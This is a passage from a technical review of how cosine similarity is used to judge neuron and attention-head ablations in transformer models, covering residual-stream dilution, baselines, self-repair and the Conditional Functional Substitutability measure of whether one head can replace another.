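| 160 | 0.039 | 0.980 | 0.198 |
| 410 (10 percent) | 0.100 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| 2,048 (half) | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

Deleting 20 average coordinates gives a cosine similarity of 0.998 when nothing else in the layer changes. Cosine similarity also makes small losses look smaller than the relative change does. When the deleted coordinates hold a small fraction $f$ of the output's squared length, $1-\cos$ is about $f/2$, while the relative change is $\sqrt{f}$. A score of 0.998 therefore corresponds to a change of 7 percent of the output's length.

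Researchers often ablate atypical neurons. If each of the 20 neurons held ten times the average share, the score would be 0.975. In the grouped-query baseline of Qiu and colleagues, deleting 20 columns of $W_V$ removes 160 output coordinates and gives a score of 0.980.

The formula is exact only when neurons are set to zero. With mean ablation or resampling, the replacement values also contribute to the dot product and the length of $a'$. The formula doesn't apply to query and key neurons, because removing them changes the attention weights.

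### After the output projection

The derivation relies on the deleted and surviving parts of the output being perpendicular, which is always true of separate coordinates. But the rows of $W_O$ that these coordinates scale can have different lengths and overlapping directions. Suppose an output has two coordinates, both equal to 1, and an ablation deletes the second. Before the projection the cosine similarity is 0.707. After it, the score depends on the two rows of $W_O$:

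| Rows of $W_O$ | Cosine similarity after the projection |
|---|---|
| Perpendicular, equal length | 0.707 |
| Perpendicular, deleted row ten times shorter | 0.995 |
| Perpendicular, deleted row ten times longer | 0.100 |
| Identical | 1 |
| Opposite directions, deleted row twice as long | −1 |

The formula would still hold after the projection only if all the rows were perpendicular and equally long. Real projections are far from this. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared attention outputs before and after $W_O$ in several model families. They measured the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the outputs' variation is spread. After the projection it was only about 60 percent of the available dimensions, or around 2,500 of 4,096 in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 90 percent for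 MLP outputs. Part of the reason is that $W_O$ shrinks some directions much more than others, so a deletion along a strongly shrunk direction barely changes the later score.

The score before the projection is easier to attribute to particular neurons, while the score after it compares what the layer adds to the residual stream. A study that reports only one of these scores should specify which.

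It is also easy to capture the wrong vector. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, guard against this by rebuilding the head outputs from the recorded attention weights and values and comparing them with the actual input to the output projection. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the relative error was 0.0002 with the correct layout and between 1.39 and 1.50 when they reversed the order of the heads, shifted it or left out a transpose. Reversing or shifting the order doesn't change the array's shape, so the code would run without any warning.

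### Heads, layers and the residual stream

Computing the score over a whole layer makes a change in one head look smaller. If the 20 deleted coordinates all belong to one head with 128 coordinates of equal size, the cosine similarity is 0.919 for that head, compared with 0.998 for the layer.

Adding the residual stream dilutes it much further. Many pruning studies compare the stream just before an attention layer, $x$, with the stream just after it, $x+u$, where $u$ is the attention output. They treat the layer as redundant if the cosine similarity is close to 1. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *GatePrune*, argue that this is not enough to show that the layer adds little. If $u$ is a positive multiple of $x$, the cosine similarity is exactly 1, however long $u$ is. For updates that are small relative to the stream, they derive the approximation

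$$1-\cos(x,x+u) \approx \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\lVert x\rVert^2} - \frac{(x\cdot u)^2}{2\lVert x\rVert^4}.$$

The second term subtracts the part of $u$ that is parallel to $x$, leaving half the squared relative length of the perpendicular part.

To capture the whole update, they divided the summed lengths of a layer's attention outputs by the summed lengths of its inputs. This norm ratio had three phases in two Vicuna models and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. In early layers, the attention output was longer than the input it was added to. The ratio then leveled off through the middle layers and fell in late layers, until the attention output was only a small fraction of the input's length.

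When the attention output is short relative to the residual stream, including the stream in the comparison makes high similarity scores almost unavoidable. In layer 30 of an older 40-layer Llama model, Saikumar and Varghese measured a ratio of 0.08 between the two lengths. They removed that layer's attention output completely, passed the result through the following MLP and compared it with the intact result. The cosine similarity was 0.997. We get the same value if we ignore the MLP and assume the attention output is perpendicular to the stream, since $1/\sqrt{1+0.08^2} = 0.997$. Under the same assumptions, deleting 10 percent of the attention output's squared length would give a similarity of about 0.9997 with the stream included and 0.949 without it.

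The MLP can also affect the similarity. The last layer of the same model had a low ratio too, but removing its attention gave a similarity of 0.980, lower than for any of the 16 layers the pruning method removed.

Their argument about parallel changes also applies to comparing $a$ with $a'$. Removing a query neuron might move attention from an informative token to one with a very short value vector. The output would then shrink but keep nearly the same direction, so the cosine similarity would stay close to 1 even though the layer added much less to the stream. Reporting the ratio $\lVert a'\rVert/\lVert a\rVert$ next to the cosine similarity would reveal the shrinkage.

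One can also compare the attention outputs of a later layer, where the score reflects both the original change and how the layers in between altered it. The score may be lower there than in the ablated layer because later layers can amplify small changes, as Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*.

### When unrelated outputs already look alike

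A cosine similarity of 0.9 sounds high, but two outputs can reach it without having anything specific in common. Suppose every attention output in a layer is the sum of a shared vector $m$ of length 3 and an input-specific vector of length 1, with all of these vectors perpendicular to one another. For two unrelated inputs with specific parts $s$ and $t$,

$$\cos(m+s,\,m+t) = \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m+s\rVert\,\lVert m+t\rVert} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\cdot\sqrt{10}} = 0.9.$$

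An ablation that erased everything specific to the input and left only $m$ would give a similarity of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.949. Deleting 10 percent of the coordinates, all of average size, would give the same similarity, because the input-specific part holds exactly 10 percent of the squared length.

Averaging the vectors over tokens before comparing them makes the problem worse, since the specific parts partly cancel and the shared part doesn't. Mitra and Kumar derive the expected similarity of two unrelated averages over $m$ and $n$ tokens as roughly

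$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}},$$

where $\rho$ is the squared length of the specific part divided by that of the shared part. In the example $\rho$ is 1/9, so the similarity rises from 0.9 for single tokens to 0.989 for averages over 10 tokens and 0.999 over 100. In four code models, the ratio of text lengths alone explained 52 to 75 percent of the variation in how similar Python programs appeared to their translations, relative to other pairs of languages. In an ablation test the two texts are identical, but averaging can still hide losses that go in opposite directions on different tokens. It is safer to compute one score per token and average the scores.

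Real models have large shared vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports how far the average representation of each word or word piece lies from the overall average in GPT-2 and Gemma-2. In GPT-2, this distance was around 0.8 times the length of the overall average vector in early and middle layers and 0.3 times in the last layer, close to the ratio in the example. In Gemma-2's deeper layers, it was 0.6 to 0.7 times. These numbers leave out variation between contexts, and including it would make the specific part larger.

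Sometimes a few coordinates account for most of the similarity. Cosine similarity is a sum of one term per coordinate, $u_iv_i/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated separately. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured these contributions for random pairs of tokens in four models. In GPT-2's last layer, the average similarity was 0.885, and a single coordinate contributed 76 percent of it. In one layer of XLNet, another early language model, the average was 0.981, and one coordinate contributed more than 99 percent. The coordinates that contributed most to the similarity were not the ones whose removal changed the models' predictions most.

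Newer models have a more extreme version of this pattern, limited to a few tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied models from the Llama and Qwen families, up to Qwen3, for massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. One or two early blocks create these values, and they persist until late blocks cancel them. Each block in between typically adds 100 to 1,000 times less to these coordinates than they already contain. If an attention output is 100 times shorter than the stream on such a token, deleting it still leaves a cosine similarity of at least 0.99995 when the stream is added before comparing. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations also keep a stable direction once formed, which makes representations less diverse.

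All of these measurements come from the residual stream, not from attention outputs. Attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of the attention regardless of their meaning, could create a similar shared vector in the attention outputs. Basavaraj and Kumar found that GPT-2 places on average 40 percent of its attention on the first token and only 0.3 percent on each of the next three. Every later token that attends to the first one receives a multiple of the same value vector. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations and normalization together give sink tokens nearly constant representations, so this vector should also be similar across texts. How much it raises the similarity of attention outputs depends on the vector's length.

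Basavaraj and Kumar also measured similarity in individual head outputs before the projection. They compared each output with the value vector of its own token and with the value vector of a random earlier token. In Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine similarity was 0.340 for the token's own vector and 0.198 for the random one, so 58 percent of the measured similarity was background. This share ranged from 48 to 63 percent across nine models.

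The background similarity differs from one comparison to another and can be close to zero. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares what adjacent layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream on different tokens. The average cosine similarity was −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.016.

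### Baselines for a score

The simplest baseline for the shared part is the similarity between intact outputs on unrelated inputs, measured at the same point in the same layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 random pairs. It also divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. A ratio near 1 indicates a dominant shared direction. In the example above, the baseline similarity is 0.9 and the ratio is 0.949.

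Centring removes the shared part by subtracting the average output before computing the cosine similarity. Both runs should use the average from the intact model. Subtracting a separate average from each run, as CKA does, would hide any shift that the ablation causes equally on every token. In the example, an ablated output that contains only the shared vector becomes zero after centring, so the relative L2 change becomes 1. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which stops a few highly variable coordinates from dominating. This treats all coordinates as equally important, which they may not be.

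A matched random control measures the effect of an arbitrary deletion by ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers and matrices. It needs several random draws and a large enough deletion, as Saikumar and Varghese's experiments on whole attention layers illustrate. They removed layers either at random or by the usual cosine criterion, then measured perplexity, a standard score for how poorly a model predicts text.

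| Model | Attention layers removed | Perplexity, random layers | Perplexity, layers chosen by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1 | 6.82 | 7.23 |
| Vicuna-7B | 10 | 355.87 | 12.55 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1 | 6.51 | 6.35 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10 | 54.51 | 9.79 |

With one layer removed, choosing at random worked slightly better than choosing by cosine similarity in Vicuna and slightly worse in Llama. Choosing by cosine similarity was clearly better only when more layers were removed.

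Random neurons are too weak a control if the chosen neurons are unusually large, which is likely when a method such as that of Chen and colleagues ranks value neurons by the size of their contribution. A norm-matched control uses random neurons that together hold the same share of the squared length. In Basavaraj and Kumar's training experiment, letting a model remove the part of each head's output that lies along the token's own value vector slightly improved its predictions, while removing a fixed random direction made no detectable difference. But they did not match the two removals in size, which may explain the different results. In GPT-2, where the average cosine similarity with the own-value direction is 0.483, removing that direction would delete at least 23 percent of the squared length on average, compared with about 1.6 percent for a random direction in 64 dimensions.

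Zeroing value neurons gives a score of $\sqrt{1-f}$ before the output projection, whichever neurons one zeroes, so a norm-matched control with the same $f$ on every token must get exactly the same score. The two scores can differ only after the projection or in later layers. For comparisons there, the control should match the length of what the neurons add after the projection.

The average score can also hide a few badly damaged tokens. If 98 tokens score 1 and two score 0, the average is 0.98, the same as if all 100 had scored 0.98. *SkipGPT* (2025) compared the input and output of attention modules and found that most tokens in one early layer scored between 0.1 and 0.4, while all tokens in the final layer scored between 0.9 and 1. Reporting a low percentile along with the average would reveal such differences.

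Repeating the measurement on other texts is useful too, but a stable score isn't necessarily informative. Basavaraj and Kumar split their texts into two halves and ranked the heads separately on each. When they ranked heads by the cosine similarity between a head's output and its own value vector, the correlations between the two halves were above 0.99 in three models. When they ranked heads by how much removing the value vector's direction affected the model's predictions, the correlations were 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M.

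## What high similarity after an ablation shows and does not show

Suppose a researcher switches off twenty attention neurons that respond to French text. The cosine similarity between the layer's outputs before and after is 0.998, and the researcher concludes that other neurons have taken over. The conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The model uses the twenty neurons for something.
2. With those neurons off, the layer's attention output is almost the same as before.
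3. The output could have stayed almost the same only if other neurons made up for the loss.

Premise 1 needs separate evidence, since a neuron can respond to French without the model using it to process French. Premise 2 is the measurement. Premise 3 is false because similarity can also stay high if the twenty neurons contributed little to begin with. Setting twenty average-sized coordinates out of 4,096 to zero gives a similarity of 0.998 even if no other neuron changes.

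*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares heads with each other in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. The three pairs of heads that were most redundant by a separate measure also had very similar average outputs, with cosine similarities of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.90. The heads in each pair work in parallel in the same layer, so any overlap between them already existed in the intact model. Similarity is not always such a good guide to redundancy. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, the cosine similarity between two components' contributions had an average rank correlation of only 0.0087 with how well one could substitute for the other.

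### Neurons in the same layer cannot respond

A transformer computes its layers in order, so the ablation does not change the ablated layer's input $X$. The output of each query, key and value neuron depends only on $X$ and the neuron's own column of weights. Zeroing one column therefore leaves the outputs of all the other neurons in the layer unchanged at every token, as long as the text is fixed.

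Removing a query or key neuron may change every coordinate of the head's output because it shifts the attention weights. That shift is a direct effect of the removal, not compensation by the surviving query and key neurons, which still add the same terms to the attention scores.

Some models are a partial exception. Qwen3, for example, rescales each head's query and key vectors to a standard length before computing attention scores. If one of 128 equally large query coordinates becomes zero before the rescaling, the other 127 grow by about 0.4 percent. This restores the vector's length but not the information in the missing coordinate.

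A more general argument also covers this exception. One can calculate the similarity score from the layer's input in the intact run, by computing the layer's output with and without the chosen neurons. This doesn't require running the rest of the ablated model. If two models have identical first ten layers, but only one has a head in layer 15 that restores information lost in layer 10, ablating the same neurons in layer 10 gives exactly the same similarity at that layer in both. The score would be the same with or without compensation, so it is not evidence for or against compensation. It also cannot detect the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe.

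### What a high score is compatible with

Similarity stays high when the zeroed neurons are idle on the tested inputs or contribute only a small share of the output. For value neurons, if similarity is measured before the output projection, these are the only explanations, because the score depends only on the neurons' share $f$ of the output's squared length.

Static redundancy can produce a low or a high similarity. Suppose a head outputs $(3,3,1)$, and the first two coordinates both encode that the subject is plural. Setting the second to zero leaves $(3,0,1)$, and the cosine similarity is only 0.725, although the first coordinate still encodes the plural. If both plural coordinates scale the same row of $W_O$, and the third scales a perpendicular row of equal length, the similarity after the projection is 0.988. Redundant value neurons can therefore produce a low score before the projection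 and a high one after it. Redundant query or key neurons can produce a high score at both points, as in the saturated-softmax example.

The ablation affects later layers only through the change in the attention output. If that output is identical at every token, every later layer computes exactly what it did before and has nothing to compensate for. A very small change can still matter, but in general, the higher the similarity, the less later components have to respond to. High similarity is therefore, if anything, evidence against takeover.

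### Where a response is possible

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as a change in later components that compensates for an ablation. A later component can only compensate by changing its output. Suppose a head in layer 15 normally outputs $(0.1, 1)$, where the first coordinate is a weak plural signal. After an ablation in layer 10 removes the main plural signal, the head outputs $(1, 1)$. The cosine similarity between these two outputs is 0.774, while a head whose output did not change would score 1. High similarity in a later layer means that the layer's output hardly changed, which counts against compensation there.

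The residual stream seems like a better place to look for a restored signal, which should make the stream more like the intact one, but similarity can also rise from layer to layer when nothing restores the signal. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the ablation adds a perpendicular difference of length 1, which gives a similarity of 0.995. If later layers add the same vectors in both runs until the stream has length 40, and the difference stays perpendicular to it, the similarity rises to 0.9997. Pochinkov and colleagues note that the stream typically grows exponentially through the layers, so this effect could be large. It helps to track the length of the difference, which stays at 1 in this example but would shrink if a later component cancelled it.

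Many methods select neurons from throughout the model, so researchers often ablate several layers at once. Neurons in layer 20 can then respond to the removal of neurons in layer 5, and could in principle offset the loss of other neurons in layer 20. One could test this by computing layer 20's output twice with the same layer 20 neurons zeroed, first using the layer's input from the intact model and then using its input from the ablated run. If the second output is closer to layer 20's output in the intact model, the surviving neurons have offset part of the loss.

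For zeroed value neurons, this comparison works only after the output projection. Before the projection, the deleted coordinates stay at zero whatever the other neurons do, so the cosine similarity cannot exceed $\sqrt{1-f}$. It reaches that limit only if the remaining coordinates keep their original values or all scale by the same positive factor. After the projection, the remaining coordinates can move the output in the missing direction because the rows of $W_O$ overlap.

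When the model generates text, the ablated layer can also respond to the ablation, because a single changed token gives every layer different input from then on. For instance, the ablated model might write out an intermediate step that the intact model skipped. The two runs then process different texts, so comparing their attention outputs token by token no longer isolates the effect of the ablation. Running the ablated model on the intact model's text removes this difference.

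Retraining allows the most change because it alters the weights. As with the gated heads of 2019, the surviving neurons' behavior after retraining does not show how they would have behaved before it.

### When similarity and function come apart

Similarity can be a poor measure of function. For example, suppose a layer's attention output is $(10, 0, 1)$, and the only later layer that depends on it uses only the third coordinate.

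| Coordinate zeroed | New output | Cosine similarity | Relative L2 change | Signal the later layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | (10, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0 |
| First | (0, 0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.995 | 1 |

Zeroing the third coordinate destroys the function but hardly changes the output. The function stays intact when the first coordinate is zeroed, even though the output changes almost completely. The relative L2 change is no better than cosine similarity here, because it also measures how much the output changes, regardless of whether the function uses the part that changed.

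The example leaves out normalization, the rescaling that most transformers apply to the residual stream before each layer. If this attention output were the whole stream, removing the first coordinate would make the third about ten times larger after rescaling, which could disturb the later layer even though the signal it uses was still present. In a real model, the rest of the stream would usually reduce this effect.

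Something like this may explain a result in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a language model's weights into subcomponents and traces which of them help it predict a closing angle bracket. In one attention layer, ablating all but one of the output subcomponents in this trace only lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.498. Ablating the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. The paper suggests that this subcomponent acts as a kind of bias that sets the typical size of later activations and does nothing more sophisticated. In the previous layer, keeping only the corresponding subcomponent was not enough to preserve the prediction, and the probability fell below 0.001 under a harsher form of ablation. The experiment ablated pieces of weight matrices, not single neurons, and measured the prediction rather than output similarity. Still, the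 most damaging ablation in the first case probably did not remove the most information.

There is also no general threshold below which similarity means that the model has stopped working. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four benchmarks fell to zero only when random ablation approached 10 percent of all neurons. In a single attention layer, zeroing a tenth of the value coordinates gives a similarity of 0.949 if those coordinates are of average size, and zeroing half gives 0.707. Yet Mistral 7B kept most of its next-token accuracy when Pochinkov and colleagues zeroed half of its attention neurons. Someone who looked only at the similarity of the attention outputs would have guessed that Mistral was damaged more than Llama. The comparison is rough, because the Llama ablation also removed MLP neurons and answering benchmark questions is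 a different task from predicting the next token.

### What the score does establish

High cosine similarity after an ablation shows that, on the tested inputs, the layer's output points in nearly the same direction as before. It does not show that the change was small, because cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths. At a similarity of 0.99, the difference between the two output vectors is at least 14 percent of the original vector's length, and it has no upper limit unless the ratio of the two lengths is known.

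To get from there to a claim about the model's behavior, one has to know how sensitive the later layers are. Let $F$ be a quantity that depends on the attention output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. If $F$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the output, then

$$|F(a)-F(a')| \le L\,\lVert a-a'\rVert.$$

In the example, $F$ is the third coordinate, so $L = 1$. Zeroing that coordinate moves the output by a distance of 1, so the inequality allows $F$ to change by 1, which is the whole signal. The bound is correct but does not rule out a total loss. In a real model, $L$ is hard to calculate, and a value large enough to hold for every direction will often make the bound too loose to be useful.

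A more informative estimate takes direction into account. If $g$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to the attention output, then for small changes

$$F(a')-F(a) \approx g\cdot(a'-a).$$

Here $g$ is $(0,0,1)$, so the estimate is −1 for zeroing the third coordinate and 0 for zeroing the first, and both are exactly right. The estimate is less reliable for large ablations, because later softmaxes and activation functions are not linear. When it differs from the actual change in $F$, the cause may be compensation or ordinary non-linearity.

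High similarity on a narrow set of inputs can be misleading because the ablated neurons may matter on inputs that weren't tested. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ablations in six models across 46 tasks. For each task, the experimenters replaced the values of the most important 0.1 percent of neurons with values from another input. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 percent and on tasks from other domains by less than 0.5 percent. Someone who tested those neurons only on physical reasoning, for example, could have concluded that they were dispensable or that something had replaced them.

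### The test as a cheap screen

Even without the claim about takeover, output similarity could be defended as a quick way to find neurons that the model may be able to do without. Experiments that need more computation could then establish why. Llama-7B has 131,072 value coordinates across its 32 layers. Measuring how each one affects the final prediction would take 131,072 ablated runs per text, whereas one intact run provides everything needed to calculate each coordinate's similarity score in its own layer. Chen and colleagues also considered switching neurons off one at a time too computationally demanding, and used a parallel method instead.

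The best evidence for this kind of screen comes from removing whole attention layers. Saikumar and Varghese removed seven from Vicuna-13B. Perplexity was 67.09 when they chose the layers at random and 6.24 when they used the usual cosine criterion, so the criterion can find layers that the model hardly needs.

But finding removable attention layers does not require detecting a takeover. Saikumar and Varghese propose that deeper attention layers learn during training to suppress their own outputs, which would make them nearly idle. Their method ranks layers using only the query and key weights, without running the model, so it cannot detect a response to an ablation. It matched the cosine criterion exactly with seven layers removed from Vicuna-13B, and did better with 13 removed from Vicuna-7B, with a perplexity of 16.64 against 20.46.

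The criterion also works less well on larger units. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, using it to select and remove eight of the 40 blocks (each an attention layer and an MLP) lowered average accuracy by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points. Success with whole attention layers is therefore weak evidence that similarity would work for screening single neurons.

Evidence at the neuron level is mixed. Chen and colleagues and Cui and colleagues treat a neuron as important if removing it changes the model's output embedding by more than a threshold. In Chen and colleagues' models, usually fewer than 1 percent of neurons met this threshold for a given language. Deactivating them broke the models, while deactivating the same number of random neurons barely changed perplexity. Cui and colleagues found that most of the neurons that text-only and vision-language models share when reasoning through problems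 were important. Deactivating the shared neurons reduced accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, to 0.0 in three vision-language models. Deactivating random neurons from the same layers and matrices did much less damage.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite for attention neurons alone. Masking the 1,000 that ranked highest on its importance score raised perplexity only mildly, whereas masking a handful of neurons elsewhere in the models could cause catastrophic failures. Differences in the models, the ranking or the number of neurons could explain the conflict. Chen and colleagues and Cui and colleagues also removed MLP neurons along with the attention neurons, which could explain it too, since neither result isolates the effect of the attention neurons.

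Even when a threshold finds important neurons, it is a poor guide to how important they are. Chen and colleagues compared neurons that passed the threshold for all six languages (shared neurons) with neurons that passed for only one. In early models such as LLaMA-1-7B, the two groups were about equally important per neuron. In the Qwen2.5 models, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the single-language neurons. The shared neurons may also have changed the output embedding more, because the threshold sets only a minimum change.

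A sensible screen would therefore compare the similarity score with norm-matched controls, then directly test how ablating the neurons that look dispensable changes the model's predictions. It would still miss weak signals that later layers depend on, like the third coordinate of $(10,0,1)$, unless the prediction tests included at least a sample of the neurons with the highest similarity scores.

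### What a low score means

For zeroed value neurons, a low score before the projection means that the neurons held much of the output's length. A cosine similarity of 0.5, for example, means they held 75 percent of the squared length. For query and key neurons, a low score means that the attention weights moved to tokens with different values. A low score does not show that the model has lost a function or that nothing has replaced it.

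The lost part may contain little information about the input. In the earlier example, an attention output combines a shared vector of length 3 with a perpendicular, input-specific vector of length 1. Erasing the shared vector gives a similarity of 0.316, although everything specific to the input survives. The model may still need the shared vector, as it apparently needed the bias-like subcomponent above, but the low score cannot show whether it does.

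The replacement value can also cause damage beyond the loss of information. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that a replacement further from a neuron's default value adds more noise to the residual stream. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zeroing and mean ablation as doses of different sizes and compares them with the range seen in normal operation. A neuron that the model hardly uses can therefore produce a low similarity score if its replacement value is extreme enough. Repeating the test with values from similar inputs helps to separate this damage from the loss of information, since each of those values is at least normal on its own.

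A low score does not rule out a takeover either. If zeroing neurons in layer 10 removes a strong plural signal, similarity at layer 10 will be low. A head in layer 15 may then supply the signal, and the model may still choose the right verb. The score at layer 10 stays low because that layer's output is computed before layer 15 runs.

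## Whether components with similar outputs can replace each other

In the most direct tests, which used attention heads, cosine similarity between two components' outputs was a poor guide to whether one could replace the other. Besides comparing a single layer's output before and after an ablation, researchers compare the outputs of different components in the intact model, assuming that those with similar outputs can replace each other. If that were true, they could find likely substitutes for an ablated neuron by looking for neurons with similar outputs.

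### Replacing one head with another

*Effective Does Not Mean Useful* introduces a score called Conditional Functional Substitutability (CFS), which measures how well head $j$ can replace head $i$ in the same layer on a particular input. It takes four steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its prediction.
2. Remove head $i$ and measure how far the prediction moves. Call this discrepancy $D^{\text{drop}}$. For predictions that are probabilities, it is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
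3. With head $i$ still off, multiply head $j$'s contribution to the residual stream by a factor $\alpha$. Try many values of $\alpha$ and keep the one that brings the prediction closest to the original. Call the remaining discrepancy $D^*$.
4. Compute the share of the damage that head $j$ repaired:

$$S_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{D^*}{D^{\text{drop}}}.$$

A score of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means that rescaling head $j$ did not help. The score is undefined when removing head $i$ has almost no effect, because the division would be unstable.

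As an example, suppose an attention output has three coordinates, but later layers use only the first two, and let the discrepancy be the squared distance in those two. Head $i$ contributes $(2,0,3)$, so removing it causes a discrepancy of $2^2 = 4$. There are three candidate substitutes:

| Candidate | Contribution | Cosine with head $i$ | Best $\alpha$ | Remaining discrepancy | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
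| A | (0, 1, 3) | 0.79 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B | (2, 1, −1) | 0.11 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | (−2, 0, 1) | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Head A cannot replace head $i$, because the two are similar only in the coordinate that later layers do not use. Multiplying head B by 1.8 adds $(1.6, 0.8)$ to the first two coordinates. This leaves a gap of $(0.4, -0.8)$, so the discrepancy is $0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8$.

Head C gets a perfect score without doing what head $i$ does. Its output pointed in the opposite direction to head $i$'s, so turning it off cancels the loss of head $i$. This can also happen in the real experiments, at least in those on model size, where the search covered factors from 0 to 3. A high CFS score can therefore mean that two heads had opposing outputs.

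In this simplified setting, $S$ equals the squared cosine between the two heads' effects on what later layers use, as long as the search includes the best factor. This should roughly hold for small changes in a real model, where KL divergence is approximately quadratic. Cosine similarity is therefore a suitable measure, but only when applied to the heads' downstream effects rather than their outputs.

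Even a perfect score is not evidence of takeover, because the experimenter rescales head $j$, which would not have changed in an ordinary ablation.

### What predicts a good substitute

The first experiment used a vision transformer and 12 images. Each of the six heads in each of the 12 layers had five candidate substitutes. Each pairing of a head with an image was one case, giving 864 cases, and in each case the candidates could be ranked by $S$ and by several simpler measures. The table shows how well the rankings agreed on average.

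| Measure used to rank the candidates | Average rank correlation with $S$ |
|---|---|
| Taylor importance | 0.239 |
| Similarity of attention maps | 0.018 |
| Cosine between contributions | 0.009 |
| Distance between contributions (closest first) | 0.000 |
| Cosine between parameters | −0.005 |
| Length of the candidate's contribution | −0.013 |

Taylor importance uses the gradient to estimate how much the model's loss depends on a head. A candidate's score is the same whichever head it is supposed to replace, yet Taylor importance was the only measure that clearly predicted $S$. With five candidates, a single rank correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over the 861 cases with a defined correlation reduces this to about 0.017 if the cases are independent. The other five averages are therefore indistinguishable from zero. The real uncertainty is somewhat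 larger because all the cases come from the same 12 images.

Cosine similarity may have failed partly because it does not account for what later layers do with the outputs. In another vision transformer, DeiT-S, small networks learned to predict $S$ from different kinds of information. The rank correlation between their predictions and the true scores was 0.279 when they used the heads' contributions after the output projection and 0.470 when they used gradients from later layers. The contributions therefore contain some information about substitutability that plain cosine similarity does not capture.

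Opposing heads may be another reason. Ranking by cosine puts them last, while $S$ may put them first, as it does with head C. Ranking by the absolute value of the cosine would be a fairer test.

The cosine similarity between two heads' parameters changes when a head's weights are rewritten without changing what the head computes. To avoid this, *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) compares the products $W_QW_K^T$ of different heads instead of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately.

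### How much depends on tuning and on the input

The average recovery in the 12-image experiment depended heavily on what the experimenter was allowed to adjust:

| Choice of substitute | Factor tuned to each input? | Average $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same head for every input | No | 0.0015 |
| Best head for each input | No | 0.121 |
| Same head for every input | Yes | 0.219 |
| Best head for each input | Yes | 0.370 |

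Without adjustment to the input, a substitute recovered almost nothing. With tuning, even randomly chosen heads and heads chosen by distance or Taylor importance recovered between 0.199 and 0.259. More than half of the best result could therefore be reached without finding the right substitute. The tuning also picks the factor that best reproduces the intact model's prediction on the same input, so the scores are best understood as upper limits on what a rescaled head could do.

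The best substitute also changed from image to image. Across 32 images, a head's most frequent best substitute was typically the best on only 31 percent of them, compared with about 29 percent if one of the five candidates were picked at random for each image. Measurement noise doesn't fully explain these changes, because the best substitute typically stayed the same for 83 percent of heads when an image's colors were slightly altered. That figure was 50 percent after a horizontal flip and 17 percent between different images. A list of substitutes based on one set of inputs may therefore be wrong for another.

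Substitution was usually a little better in one direction than in the other. The median difference between $S_{i\to j}$ and $S_{j\to i}$ was 0.08, and in about 4 percent of pairs, one head recovered more than a tenth of the damage while the other recovered nothing. A limited search range can cause some asymmetry. If two heads push a prediction the same way with strengths 4 and 1, the stronger one can fully replace the weaker one at a factor of 1.25. The weaker one, even at a factor of 3, adds only 2 of the missing 4, for a score of 0.75. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a more general reason for asymmetry. One representation may contain everything relevant in another and more, so two representations are functionally similar only if each can be mapped onto the other.

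Components were more substitutable in larger language models. The next table gives average scores for Qwen2.5 models on 32 text passages, again with the factor tuned to each input.

| Qwen2.5 model | Best of all candidates | Best of two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.273 | 0.162 |
| 3B | 0.320 | 0.195 |
| 7B | 0.371 | 0.218 |
| 14B | 0.443 | 0.275 |

Larger models have more heads to choose from, which by itself raises the score of the best one. The last column allows only two candidates, which removes this advantage, and the scores still rise. In vision transformers, the score for the best of all candidates rose from 0.338 to 0.603 as models got larger, but the two-candidate score first fell and then rose. The comparison with cosine similarity used only images, so these results do not show whether cosine works better in language models.

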